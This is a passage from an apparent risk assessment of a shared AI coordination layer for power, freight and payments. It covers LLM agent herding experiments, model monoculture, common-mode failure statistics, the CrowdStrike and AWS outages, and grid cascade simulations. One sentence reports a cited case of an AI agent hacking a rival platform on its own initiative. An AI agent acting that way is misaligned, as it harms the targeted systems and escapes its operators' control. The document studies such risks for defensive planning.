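*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that react to each other instead. The experiment copies the Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, sometimes after seeing how often others had downloaded them. Each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups saw how many recommendations each song had already received, and others did not. The experiment used 13 models and 168,480 agents, with one model per group.

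Seeing the counts shifted the agents' recommendations away from their independent judgment much more than it had shifted people's. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the average shift was about nine times the human one when the titles were in random order and about four times when the most popular songs were at the top. With the sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for every model. People's later choices moved back toward the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but the agents' choices did not do so consistently.

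The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to real recordings, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and could sample as many as they liked. The differences between models are more reliable because all the models did the same task. GPT-5 herded about as much as people when the lists were sorted, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people had.

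More capable models therefore herded less in the song experiment but made more similar choices in the trading scenarios. These results are compatible because the models in the trading scenarios were never shown each other's choices. A capable model may be little influenced by what others choose and still reach the same conclusion as other capable models that have the same information. In a shared layer, better models would probably make sites less likely to copy their neighbors but could make them more likely to all react to a forecast in the same way.

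In trading experiments at the Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents. The survey also cites a test called Fin-Bias, in which models copied analysts' ratings from the text they were given.

The main difference is probably whether an agent has its own information. A trader with private information about an asset's value has good reason to rely on it. The agents in the song experiment had no private information, their task had no correct answer, and at first they saw only titles, so the counts were among their few useful clues. When Hashemi and colleagues let them read 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live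 markets.

By analogy, a depot's agent that reads its own meters and stock levels should be harder to sway than one that gets all its information from the layer. The dependency map can record which kind of agent each site has. But local readings help only if the agent uses them. Ross's agents received a signal of the true value but gave it too little weight once the comments contradicted it.

Another experiment tested whether AI agents can avoid each other when they have a reason to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and others had to differ from one. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of the same model, gave the same answer:

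| Task | People | Copies of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the similarity in the first row *primary monoculture*. *Strategic monoculture* means that agents become more or less alike in response to incentives. When the models had a reason to differ, they agreed less, but they still gave the same answer far more often than people did. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed least under this condition, at 11 percent of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time.

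The difficulty matters for a layer that asks sites to spread out their demand. Each site's agent might understand the request perfectly well and still choose the same "unusual" hour as all the others. The models in these experiments were:

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6; Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash; GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano; Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 4 Scout (seven of these eight in the comparison of pairs) |
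| Hashemi and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 3 Flash; Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B; DeepSeek-R1 and V3.1; Qwen3-Next 80B |
| Ballestero and colleagues | GPT-4o and o4-mini; Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro; Gemma 3 27B; DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller DeepSeek models; Llama 3.3; Phi-4 and its reasoning version; Qwen3 14B and 32B |

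All of these models are less capable than the best ones of late 2026, which is a limitation where the results depend on capability. None of the experiments put the agents in charge of infrastructure. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, include herding by trading agents in a smart grid among their risk patterns, but they derive it from a scenario and do not measure it.

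### Testing the remedies

Random delays are the simplest way to break up a synchronized response. Nardelli and Kühnlenz simulated appliances that postpone their next cycle when the voltage falls below 98 percent of normal. The appliances all reacted together, so the voltage overshot and kept swinging after the original problem was over. When each appliance waited a random time or acted only with a certain probability, the voltage settled if the settings were well tuned.

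To reduce the peak much, the delay has to be long compared with the time a device runs. In one of Han's cases, a battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours and takes five hours to fill at 2 kilowatts. If 100,000 empty batteries start charging at random times within one hour, the load rises more gradually, but all of them are running by the end of the hour and the peak is still 200 megawatts. Spreading the starts over ten hours would cut the peak to about 100 megawatts, but many households would miss the cheapest electricity.

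If language-model agents control the devices, ordinary software should pick the delays. Ballestero and colleagues found that models were better at giving different answers from each other when they first listed many answers and then chose one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also helped, but people still did better than models at extreme settings. If two sites each use a proper random number generator to choose one of the day's 96 quarter-hours, they will pick the same one about 1 percent of the time. Each site's generator needs a different starting value, or every site will produce the same delay.

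Varied thresholds suit a data center better than a delay if it has to protect its computers within a fraction of a second. In the 2024 event, no more than four voltage dips occurred within any one minute. A site set to disconnect at the fourth dip would have done so about five seconds after those that disconnected at the third, and one that waited for a fifth dip within a minute would have stayed on the grid. Similarly, if German solar installations had had frequency limits spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 hertz, a rise to 50.3 hertz would have disconnected about 0.9 gigawatts instead of 9. Each group's disconnection would also have lowered the frequency, making the next group less likely to disconnect.

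Varied thresholds do much less to prevent synchronization when agents respond to a shared price. Krause's million consumers had different acceptable prices and still synchronized, because a long wait raised so many of those prices. The varied target temperatures in the simulation by Nazir and Hiskens failed for a similar reason. An assessor of a proposal with varied settings should therefore ask whether prolonged exposure to the same signal could synchronize the devices again.

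Using different models removes only part of the correlation. Ross and colleagues attribute the shared part of agents' behavior to a common model family and to common circumstances, such as identical information. Suppose, for the 1,000 devices of 1 megawatt, that the model family accounts for 20 percent of the variance, common information for 10 percent, and each device's individual behavior for the rest. With one model family, the total varies by 548 megawatts. Dividing the devices equally among four families reduces this to 388 megawatts. Even if every device used a model from a different family, the total would vary by 318 megawatts, because all the devices would receive the same information.

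Ross and colleagues argue that using more models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation, because they found no significant effect of a shared provider. But their test had too few same-provider pairs to rule out a sizable effect. They list eight models, two from each of four providers, and compare seven of them, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider.

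Their analysis also left out comparisons between copies of the same model. Ballestero and colleagues included them, and found that copies agreed 58 percent of the time when participants could give any answer, while the average over all pairs of models was 36 percent. Mixing models therefore looks worthwhile, although 36 percent is still far above the 14 percent for people. Mixing would not help much against false information that every model treats as true.

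The most promising remedy for price-driven swings is to set the signal with the response already in mind. In a simplified version of Roozbehani's model, supply rises by *c* megawatts for each extra dollar of price and demand falls by *b*. The operator assumes that demand will fall by *B*. If the price is *x* dollars too high in one interval, the error in the next is

x(B − b)/(B + c)

If the operator expects no response (*B* = 0), each interval multiplies the error by −b/c. When *b* is 1.2 times *c*, the swings grow by 20 percent each interval, as in the earlier example. If the operator instead assumes half the true response, the multiplier becomes −0.375, so each error is less than two-fifths the size of the last. Even a poor estimate of the response can therefore stabilize an unstable market.

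A single number for *b* isn't enough when devices store energy or delay their work. In Krause's simulation, demand at a given price could differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on how recently the price had been lower. The operator therefore needs to know how many batteries are empty and how many rooms are warm, as well as how consumers usually respond. A shared layer could collect those readings and give each device its own time slot instead of announcing one price to everyone. This could reduce herding, as long as the readings are correct.

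Sites can also check the signal against local conditions. In another simulation by Nardelli and Kühnlenz, washing machines measured the local voltage before starting and waited if it was too low, even when electricity was cheap, which made the voltage drops much smaller. This check needs no forecast and still works when the layer's information is wrong, but it can only respond to stress that has already reached the site.

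To compare these remedies for a particular layer, the assessor can run many copies of the proposed agents through the same recorded signals and measure the total load. The recordings should include a long expensive period followed by a sudden drop in price, and a false forecast that reaches every site. The test must also use as many agents as are planned for full deployment. In an example from Nardelli and Kühnlenz, the evening peak falls if 1 percent of appliances avoid the expensive evening hours, but if 10 percent do, they may create a new peak as soon as the price drops. A successful pilot with a few hundred homes would therefore be weak evidence that the whole region could safely join.

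## Estimating failures that strike every infrastructure at once

A defect in software that the sites share can stop them all at once. This is a common-mode failure, which, unlike a cascade, does not spread from one system to another. It also needs no signal, whereas agents that herd are reacting to one and may each be working as designed.

The cascade models take the first shock as given, so they can't estimate how often a shared defect will strike. Reliability engineers have separate models for that.

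### The beta-factor model

The simplest of these models splits each system's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

β = λ_ccf / λ

Here λ_ind covers the failures a system has on its own, and λ_ccf covers common-cause events, which the model assumes disable the whole group. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of each system's failures shared with the others. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

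Suppose the control systems for power, freight and payments each fail on one day in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability 0.001³, which is one day in a billion, or once in 2.7 million years. If they share 5 percent of their failures, the probability is about 0.05 × 0.001, which is one day in 20,000, or once in 55 years.

Even a tiny fraction of shared failures removes most of the benefit of having separate systems. If the three systems shared only one failure in a million, shared failures would be as common as independent failures that happen to coincide. Adding a fourth system would make such coincidences a thousand times rarer, but shared failures would still occur once in 55 years. Making every system twice as reliable would cut the coincidences to an eighth but shared failures only to a half.

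A real defect might stop the grid and the railway but spare the payments. The *alpha-factor* model allows for this by recording the fraction αₖ of failure events that involve exactly *k* components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses it in its own plant models. For three systems that each fail with probability *Q*, the chance that all three are down is

(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

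The first term covers three separate failures, the second covers one separate failure plus an event that disables the other two, and the third covers a single event that disables all three. The third term dominates unless α₃ is extremely small.

How often two systems fail together doesn't determine how many will fail in a bad event. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system, each with the same dependence between any two components. In the most stressed scenario, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. An assessor who tested the region's control systems two at a time could miss a large difference in risk.

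### Where the fraction comes from

The best data come from nuclear plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that in US plants from 1997 to 2015, about 0.5 percent of failures in groups of three similar components disabled all three, and 2 percent of failures in groups of two disabled both. Both figures are roughly half those for 1991 to 2005, so the fraction can change as an industry learns.

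These components are mostly pumps, valves and generators that do the same job in the same plant. The NRC has a record of 341 shared failures from 1989 to 2021, but its models leave out failures shared between different systems, and it acknowledges that this may understate the risk. Anyone assessing a coordination layer needs an estimate of those omitted failures. Only about a tenth of the 341 events involved similar components in different reactor units, which offers some reassurance about separation.

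When no failure record exists, engineers can score a design on how well it resists shared failures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, adapted such a method for software. An analyst grades eight features, including diversity, physical separation, testing and safety culture. Each grade has a point value, and β is the sum of the points divided by a constant.

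They applied it to eight identical processors that help decide when to shut down a reactor. The fraction of failures shared by all eight was 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. Most of the remaining software failures would hit both processors in one of the system's four divisions, and 0.3 percent would affect just one processor.

The software figure depends heavily on judgment. Three of the eight grades account for 98 percent of the points. Raising the grade for diversity from the worst to a middling one would cut β from 0.43 to 0.20. Bao and colleagues call their adjustment for software preliminary.

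In the same study, shared software failures hardly affected the reactor's overall shutdown reliability, because the software seldom fails and the system has a lot of redundancy. A high β is tolerable if the total failure rate is low enough.

With the one-in-a-thousand systems, the estimates give very different answers:

| Shared fraction | Basis | All three fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full independence | 2.7 million years |
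| 0.5% | Groups of three nuclear components (Ma and Kvarfordt) | 550 years |
| 4.5% | Identical processors, hardware (Bao and colleagues) | 61 years |
| 5% | The example above | 55 years |
| 43% | Identical processors, software (Bao and colleagues) | 6 years |
| 100% | One system runs everything | 2.7 years |

For a new AI layer, almost any row below the first could be right. Engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how much of it comes from shared causes, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out. Even in the nuclear industry, failures are so few that many estimates broken down by cause rest mostly on prior assumptions, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026).

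Estimating β from operating data would take too long. Over ten years, each of the three control systems would fail three or four times. The chance of seeing no shared failure in that time would be about 83 percent if β were 5 percent, and still about 21 percent if β were 43 percent. Ten years without a shared failure would rule out only values of β above about 82 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The supplier would also have replaced the model many times by then, and each new version could have a different β.

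A better approach is to estimate β as the product of two fractions that can be investigated separately. If a tenth of all control failures came through the layer and half of those hit every infrastructure, β would be 5 percent. Engineers can estimate the first fraction from a pilot. The second depends on what the sites share, and two large incidents give some idea of how a shared part fails.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

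CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the operating system of its customers' computers. The company frequently sends out files describing new attack techniques, so that the software can respond to threats without changes to its code. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files as part of regular operations, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting over and over, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported.

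The defect, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), was that the definition for one type of file listed 21 inputs while the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to check it. The July file required that check, and the sensor crashed the operating system when it tried to read a value that didn't exist.

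A check adds very little protection if it makes the same mistaken assumption as the thing it checks. CrowdStrike's automatic checker for new files, like the files themselves, assumed that there would be 21 inputs. The tests during development failed to reveal the error for the same reason the earlier files had.

The automated delivery system spread the defect by sending the file out without first trying it on a small group of computers. If 1 percent of the affected computers had received the file an hour before the rest, about 80,000 would have crashed, and CrowdStrike could have stopped the release. The company later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when and where they receive such files.

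The CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor failure hit airlines, banking and healthcare, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. These industries shared no coordination layer. By the evening of July 29, almost eleven days after the release, about 99 percent of the sensors were back online.

A backup computer didn't help if it ran Windows and had received the same file. Different software did limit the failure. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS don't use that file. A company that ran some of its essential services on Linux would have kept those services running, probably without having planned for such an event.

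### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage on October 19 and 20, 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services need. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the addresses of working servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the automation that maintains those addresses deleted all of them.

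One program writes plans that list the addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies ran in three separate zones so that a failure in one zone would not stop the updates. The sequence that night was as follows:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started a routine clean-up of old ones.
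3. The slow Enactor finally applied its plan, which was now badly out of date, over the newer one.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, although it was now in use, and DynamoDB's name led nowhere.

The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. The redundancy had protected against the loss of a zone but not against a flaw that all the copies shared, and this flaw could occur only when two copies were running at once.

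DynamoDB recovered within three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours. While the database was down, AWS's management system lost track of its physical servers. When the database returned, the system tried to register so many servers at once that the requests expired before it could finish them, and engineers had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks wrongly marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers switched off those checks too.

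The outage was therefore a cascade inside AWS but a common-mode failure for its customers. Users lost access to Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, and the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). The messaging app Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The trade publication PPC Land also named banks in its headline.

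Rented servers that were already running kept working throughout, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies, though changes took longer to reach them. A coordination layer might have kept working if it had enough servers already running and a second copy of its data elsewhere, but it would have failed if it needed to start extra servers that morning.

Other fallbacks didn't work as planned. AWS's support site moved to another region, as designed, but then a supporting system sent it invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The designers had prepared for that system to stop responding, but not for it to send invalid answers. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region because the service checked their identities through Northern Virginia.

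On the region's dependency map, a 14.5-hour outage of the layer would exceed the refrigerated depot's 12-hour limit and could make the bank miss its evening settlement. Power station P5 and the water pumps would still be within their limits. An eleven-day outage would exceed every one of these limits. Estimates of β give only the frequency of shared failures, so the assessor also has to ask how long repairs would take if every site needed them at once.

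The two incidents belong in different parts of the calculation. The nuclear definition that Ma and Kvarfordt use excludes failures caused by equipment outside the affected components, so it would treat the AWS outage as the failure of a supporting system. A cloud region that the assessor knows about should appear on the map as a node with its own failure rate, and β should cover only shared weaknesses that nobody has mapped. Counting the same cloud in both places would exaggerate the risk.

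Neither incident started with a decision by an AI model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in *The Times* of a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent hacked a rival platform by itself. We can't estimate β from one agent's behavior, but if a tendency like that came from the underlying model, every site running the model could have it.

### What separation used to provide

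Before anyone proposes a shared layer, the region's control rooms are separate in at least four ways, mostly for historical reasons:

| Barrier | How it confined failures | Effect of the layer | What the region can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different software | A bug in the rail system did not exist in the grid's | Puts the same model at every site | Separate local controllers that can run without the layer |
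| Different operators | Three teams were unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day | Gives all three teams the same advice | Staff with the authority and practice to overrule it |
| Slow manual handovers | A dispatcher might question an absurd fuel order | Sends the order in seconds | Human review of large orders that can wait |
| Update schedules that did not coincide | A bad update hit one control room | Updates every site together | Staggered updates, one infrastructure at a time |

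The manual handover is the hardest barrier to keep, because it slows coordination and speed is much of the reason for having a layer. Separate operators are easy to keep formally, but they may not judge independently. Reed and colleagues warn of a clear risk that people who review AI recommendations will eventually approve them without real scrutiny, and three teams that all do so provide no more independence than one.

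Staggered updates are probably the easiest barrier to keep. Suppose the layer receives 12 updates a year and one in 200 contains a defect that stops every site that installs it. If the grid, freight and payments all update together, the region loses all three infrastructures about once in 17 years. Now suppose the grid updates first, freight a week later and payments a week after that. If nine out of ten such defects appear within the first week, the region loses all three only about once in 170 years. The drawback is that security fixes reach the last infrastructure two weeks late, and different versions must work together in the meantime.

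Staggering the sensor's release would not have caught the original CrowdStrike defect, because the miscount did nothing until a later file exposed it. The region therefore has to stagger new data and settings as well as new versions of the program. Even that doesn't help if an outside event, such as a particular date or an extreme price that every site receives, exposes a dormant defect everywhere at once.

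The old separation was never complete either. Airlines and banks had different owners, staff and business software, but many of them ran the same security sensor on the same operating system. The β expected under a proposed layer should therefore be compared with the region's existing β, which is above zero. If the layer would raise β from 1 percent to 5 percent, it would add one total failure every 68 years to the existing one every 274 years. If the layer also halved each system's failure rate, total failures would still be two and a half times as frequent as before.

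### Whether several vendors restore independence

Buying the AI for the grid, the railway and the banks from three different companies could help prevent simultaneous failures, but it may not be enough. In the CrowdStrike incident, systems running truly different software were unaffected. However, ChatGPT and Perplexity went down together in the AWS outage, even though they come from different companies.

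Products sold under different brands can contain the same parts. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which major cloud providers supply general AI capabilities that other firms build into specialized products. Vendors in three industries could therefore be selling versions of one model. The NRC similarly warns that machines from different manufacturers do not necessarily have different designs. It groups emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers together, partly because they are likely to share maintenance practices and surroundings.

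Designs that differ in the main component can still share a smaller one. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had some backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, so that no single problem with the drive would stop them all. In 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed on both kinds.

The version of the beta-factor model that Bao and colleagues use can handle several shared parts, because it gives each one its own β and adds them up. Suppose that 30 percent of each control system's failures come from its AI model, 10 percent from its cloud, 5 percent from its data feed, and the rest from causes of its own. With the one-in-a-thousand failure rate as before, these invented figures give:

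| Arrangement | Shared fraction | All three fail about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one cloud, one data feed | 45% | 6 years |
| One model, three clouds, one data feed | 35% | 8 years |
| Three models, one cloud, one data feed | 15% | 18 years |
| Three models, three clouds, one data feed | 5% | 55 years |

Three vendors with different models make total failure three times rarer here, but still far more frequent than the once in 2.7 million years that full independence would give. The table's figures are also calculated as if different models had no defects in common. Models trained on similar data by similar methods may err in the same unusual situation, and the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues found correlated behavior across vendors. If a third of the model failures remained common to all three, the figure in the last row would return to 18 years.

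Using several vendors also makes failures more frequent. If a single vendor's failures always hit everything, all three infrastructures lose their AI on one day in a thousand, whereas with three independent vendors, one infrastructure loses its AI on about three days in a thousand. The region is better off with three vendors if the other two infrastructures can keep running. But if the infrastructures depend on each other as tightly as in the six-station example, each of those smaller failures might start a cascade, and the region could end up worse off.

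InfoQ (2025) reported that the AWS outage set off a debate about redundancy, using several regions and leaving the public cloud. Before paying for any of these, the assessor should find out which dependencies the vendors have in common. The assessor could use a questionnaire to ask each vendor which model its product is built on, which cloud regions it needs, where its data come from and which service checks its users' identities. Reed and colleagues expect gaps in the answers, because suppliers keep some risks confidential and don't know about others.

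Outage records can fill some of the gaps. AWS publishes a summary of each failure that has broad and significant effects on customers, and keeps it available for at least five years. An assessor could compare the dates of these failures with those of each vendor's own outages. The assessor could also test for dependence more directly by blocking each vendor's access to one cloud region for an hour, on a quiet day with staff standing by, and recording which services stop. This test could find links that a questionnaire would probably miss, such as Redshift's dependence on Northern Virginia.

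## Estimating how far coordination stops cascades

A shared layer that prevents enough cascades may be worth having even if it sometimes stops sending commands, sends wrong ones or fails everywhere at once. The most useful estimate of that benefit comes from Korkali and colleagues, who simulated one power grid and the communication network that helps control it. There is much less evidence on coordination between sectors, and the best of it comes from a disaster in Texas.

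### One control center for the Polish grid

The simulated grid has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines, based on data from Poland. Each run starts with the loss of randomly chosen nodes, in the main comparison 5 percent of them, or about 119 substations. The simulation then repeats four steps until no line is overloaded or 30 minutes of simulated time have passed:

1. If the grid has split into islands, each island balances its own supply and demand. Generators adjust by up to 5 percent of their rated limits, and if that isn't enough, local controls disconnect customers or generators.
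2. The simulation recalculates the flow on every line.
3. A control center takes readings from the nodes it can reach and orders cuts.
4. The most overloaded line disconnects.

The center acts once per simulated minute. It looks for the cuts that minimize

load shed + 100 × remaining overload

The controller can reduce generation and demand but can't raise either, and it can't control nodes it can't reach. Because of the factor of 100, it leaves a line overloaded only when cuts would barely relieve the overload. Korkali and colleagues found that the exact factor hardly mattered.

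Suppose three identical lines carry 30 megawatts each to a city, and each can carry 40. When one fails, the other two carry 45 each. Without a control center, one of them disconnects, the last line takes all 90 megawatts and disconnects too, and the city loses power. A center that cuts the city's demand by 10 megawatts brings both lines down to 40, and the other 80 megawatts stay on. But if the center can cut only 6 megawatts, both lines stay overloaded at 42 and the city still loses all its power, so partial control can prevent none of the blackout in a particular emergency.

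The communication network in the simulations is a copy of the grid with a tenth of its links rewired at random. Korkali and colleagues compared three variants with the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues:

| Model | When a site loses power, its communication node | When communication fails, the site | More coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Keeps working | Does not arise | Helps |
| Intermediate | Fails with a probability equal to the share of local load lost | Runs on local controls | Helps, but less |
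| Vulnerable | Same as Intermediate | Loses its generation and demand at once | Hurts |
| Percolation | Fails | Fails | Hurts |

Korkali and colleagues used 1,000 runs to estimate the chance that at least half of demand was still served at the end (or, for percolation, that half the nodes were still in the giant component). This chance rose steadily up to full coupling in the Ideal and Intermediate variants, but fell steadily with coupling in the Vulnerable variant. In an earlier version of the paper, they also calculated the average load served, which coupling reduced only slightly in the Vulnerable grid.

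The Intermediate and Vulnerable variants differ in a single rule, which amounts to whether sites have local fallback. Suppose a site has lost 30 percent of its load, so that its communication node fails with probability 0.3. In the Intermediate variant, the site keeps the other 70 percent even if the node fails. In the Vulnerable variant, it loses that too if the node fails, so its expected loss rises from 30 percent to 51 percent (0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Even a load cut that the center ordered to save a line can lead to this further loss.

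### Why percolation favors no coupling

Under percolation rules, having no coupling was best for every size of initial failure. The direction of that result was predictable, because a dependency link in a percolation model can make a node fail but can never help it survive, so extra links can only shrink the surviving component or leave it unchanged. The links in the Polish simulation also carry readings and commands, and those commands can stop a line from failing.

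The percolation result also depends on a small difference between the two networks, the tenth of the links that were rewired. If the communication network had been an exact copy of the grid, full coupling would have done no extra damage, because both networks would have broken apart in the same places.

Korkali and colleagues repeated the comparison at full coupling on four artificial networks of the same size, including a square lattice and a random network. In all four, coupling hurt under percolation rules and helped in the Intermediate variant. So the disagreement comes more from the failure rules than from the shape of the Polish grid.

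The percolation answer is still useful for some links. A depot needs electricity from its substation, but the grid gets no emergency help from the depot unless someone can adjust the depot's demand. For a link of that kind, percolation predicts the direction of the effect correctly. An assessor can go through the dependency map and work out what the layer would do with each link during a cascade. If it would do nothing with a link, that link brings only risk, though it may still save money on ordinary days.

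### What the favorable variants take for granted

The simulated center always has a correct model of the part of the grid it can see, and sites carry out its commands exactly, so the results don't cover active failure. Korkali and colleagues also didn't test a breakdown of the center, which sits at the best-connected point of the communication network.

The initial failures are random, so the 119 lost substations are scattered and many of the others still have a route to the center. A storm takes out neighboring substations, and an attacker could choose the ones around the center. Either might cut off far more of the grid with the same number of failures.

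The baseline is probably the biggest problem with using these simulations to judge an AI layer. At zero coupling, the simulated grid has no central control, whereas real grids already have control rooms connected to many of their high-voltage nodes. The simulations therefore estimate the benefit of having a control center compared with having none. An AI layer would add to or replace an existing control center, so its extra benefit could be much smaller, or close to zero if the existing operators already make nearly the same cuts in time.

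### Controllers that cut off their own communications

The center in the Polish simulations minimizes the load it sheds, regardless of what that load is for. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* shows that this can cause severe failures when communication nodes draw their power from the same grid. Its simulations use random 500-node power grids, each controlled by a communication network. A power node fails if it loses communication, and a communication node fails if it loses power. Without controls, no large component survived, whatever the size of the initial failure.

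Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay first tried a simple policy that cuts just enough supply and demand to keep every line within its limit. It helped when few nodes had failed, but the grid could not survive an initial failure of more than 10 percent. The cuts switched off communication nodes, the generators that relied on those nodes failed, and the policy then had to cut more load.

Their improved policy has two stages:

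- The controller works out which nodes are already lost because they have no path to a generator or a control center, and removes them from the calculation.
- It then finds the smallest cuts that keep every line within its limit and every remaining communication node powered.

Suppose a town uses 100 megawatts, of which 0.01 runs the router that controls a 50-megawatt generator. The simple policy might cut off the whole town to relieve a line, and the grid would then lose the generator too. The two-stage policy cuts only the other 99.99 megawatts, which relieves the line almost as much and keeps the generator running. In the simulations, a grid using the two-stage policy served nearly as much load as one that didn't depend on communications, which is the most any policy could achieve.

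That success was partly because the communication network needed only 0.01 percent of total load. The grid served less load as that share increased. An AI layer that runs from a 50-megawatt data center in a region using 5,000 megawatts needs 1 percent, a hundred times as much. Giving each communication node several sources of power helped more than giving each power node several communication nodes.

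The sensitivity tests used 30 random networks but averaged only those that some policy could have saved, so they are little use for estimating how often a network is beyond saving. They also assume that the grid settles smoothly after each cut, but in the 2003 blackout, deliberate cuts caused fluctuations that shut down some generators.

Ghasemi and de Meer's *Robustness of interdependent power grid and communication networks to cascading failures* compares the two possible responses to lost communication. Under *weak dependence*, a node that loses contact with the center keeps running, but the center can't adjust it. Under *strong dependence*, the node disconnects from the grid. The simulations start with failed lines on standard test grids of 118 and 300 nodes. Routers can also fail if rerouted messages overload them.

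They also tested a more cautious controller. The usual kind makes the smallest possible cut now, which can leave lines completely full. In the example of the city, a cut of 10 megawatts leaves both lines at exactly 40, with no room for another failure. Bringing them down to 80 percent of capacity would take a cut of 26 megawatts. The cautious controller attaches a cost to any flow above 80 percent and a higher one to flows above the limit, then weighs these costs against the load it would have to cut. With half the nodes coupled, the average unserved load was:

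| Test grid | Lines lost at the start | Dependence | Smallest immediate cut | Cautious controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 nodes | 5% | Weak | 30% | 25% |
| 118 nodes | 5% | Strong | 35% | 31% |
| 300 nodes | 1% | Weak | 34% | 27% |
| 300 nodes | 1% | Strong | 43% | 40% |

The cautious controller had more small and medium cascades but fewer severe ones. Scoring an AI layer by how little load it cuts in the first minutes would reward the wrong behavior.

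On the 118-node grid with 5 percent of lines lost, more coupling steadily reduced unserved load under weak dependence. Under strong dependence, it helped up to a point, then stopped helping or did harm. The harm was clearer when routers had 10 percent spare capacity than when they had 30 percent. In the Polish simulations, more coupling made the equivalent Vulnerable variant worse from the start. One likely reason is that the Polish runs began with failed substations, which could take communication nodes down immediately, while Ghasemi and de Meer's runs began with failed lines.

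Their results probably overstate the value of a center. They assume that every node in an island fails if the center can't balance the island using the nodes it can reach, but on a real grid local relays would disconnect some customers and might save the rest. They also assume that power failures never affect the center. Both studies still find that whether more coupling helps depends largely on how a site responds to losing contact.

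### What coordination could have changed in Texas

In February 2021, Texas grid operators ran into the same problem that makes the simple policy fail, though the supply they cut off was gas. Extreme cold had disabled power stations across the state. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Some of those customers produced or processed the gas that power stations burn.

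*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC, found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half the record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days. Power cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died.

Utilities had lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, to spare from the cuts, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the investigators surveyed were not on these lists. ERCOT decided how much load to cut and left the utilities to choose which circuits to switch off. It did not anticipate that the cuts would reduce the fuel supply to power plants on its grid.

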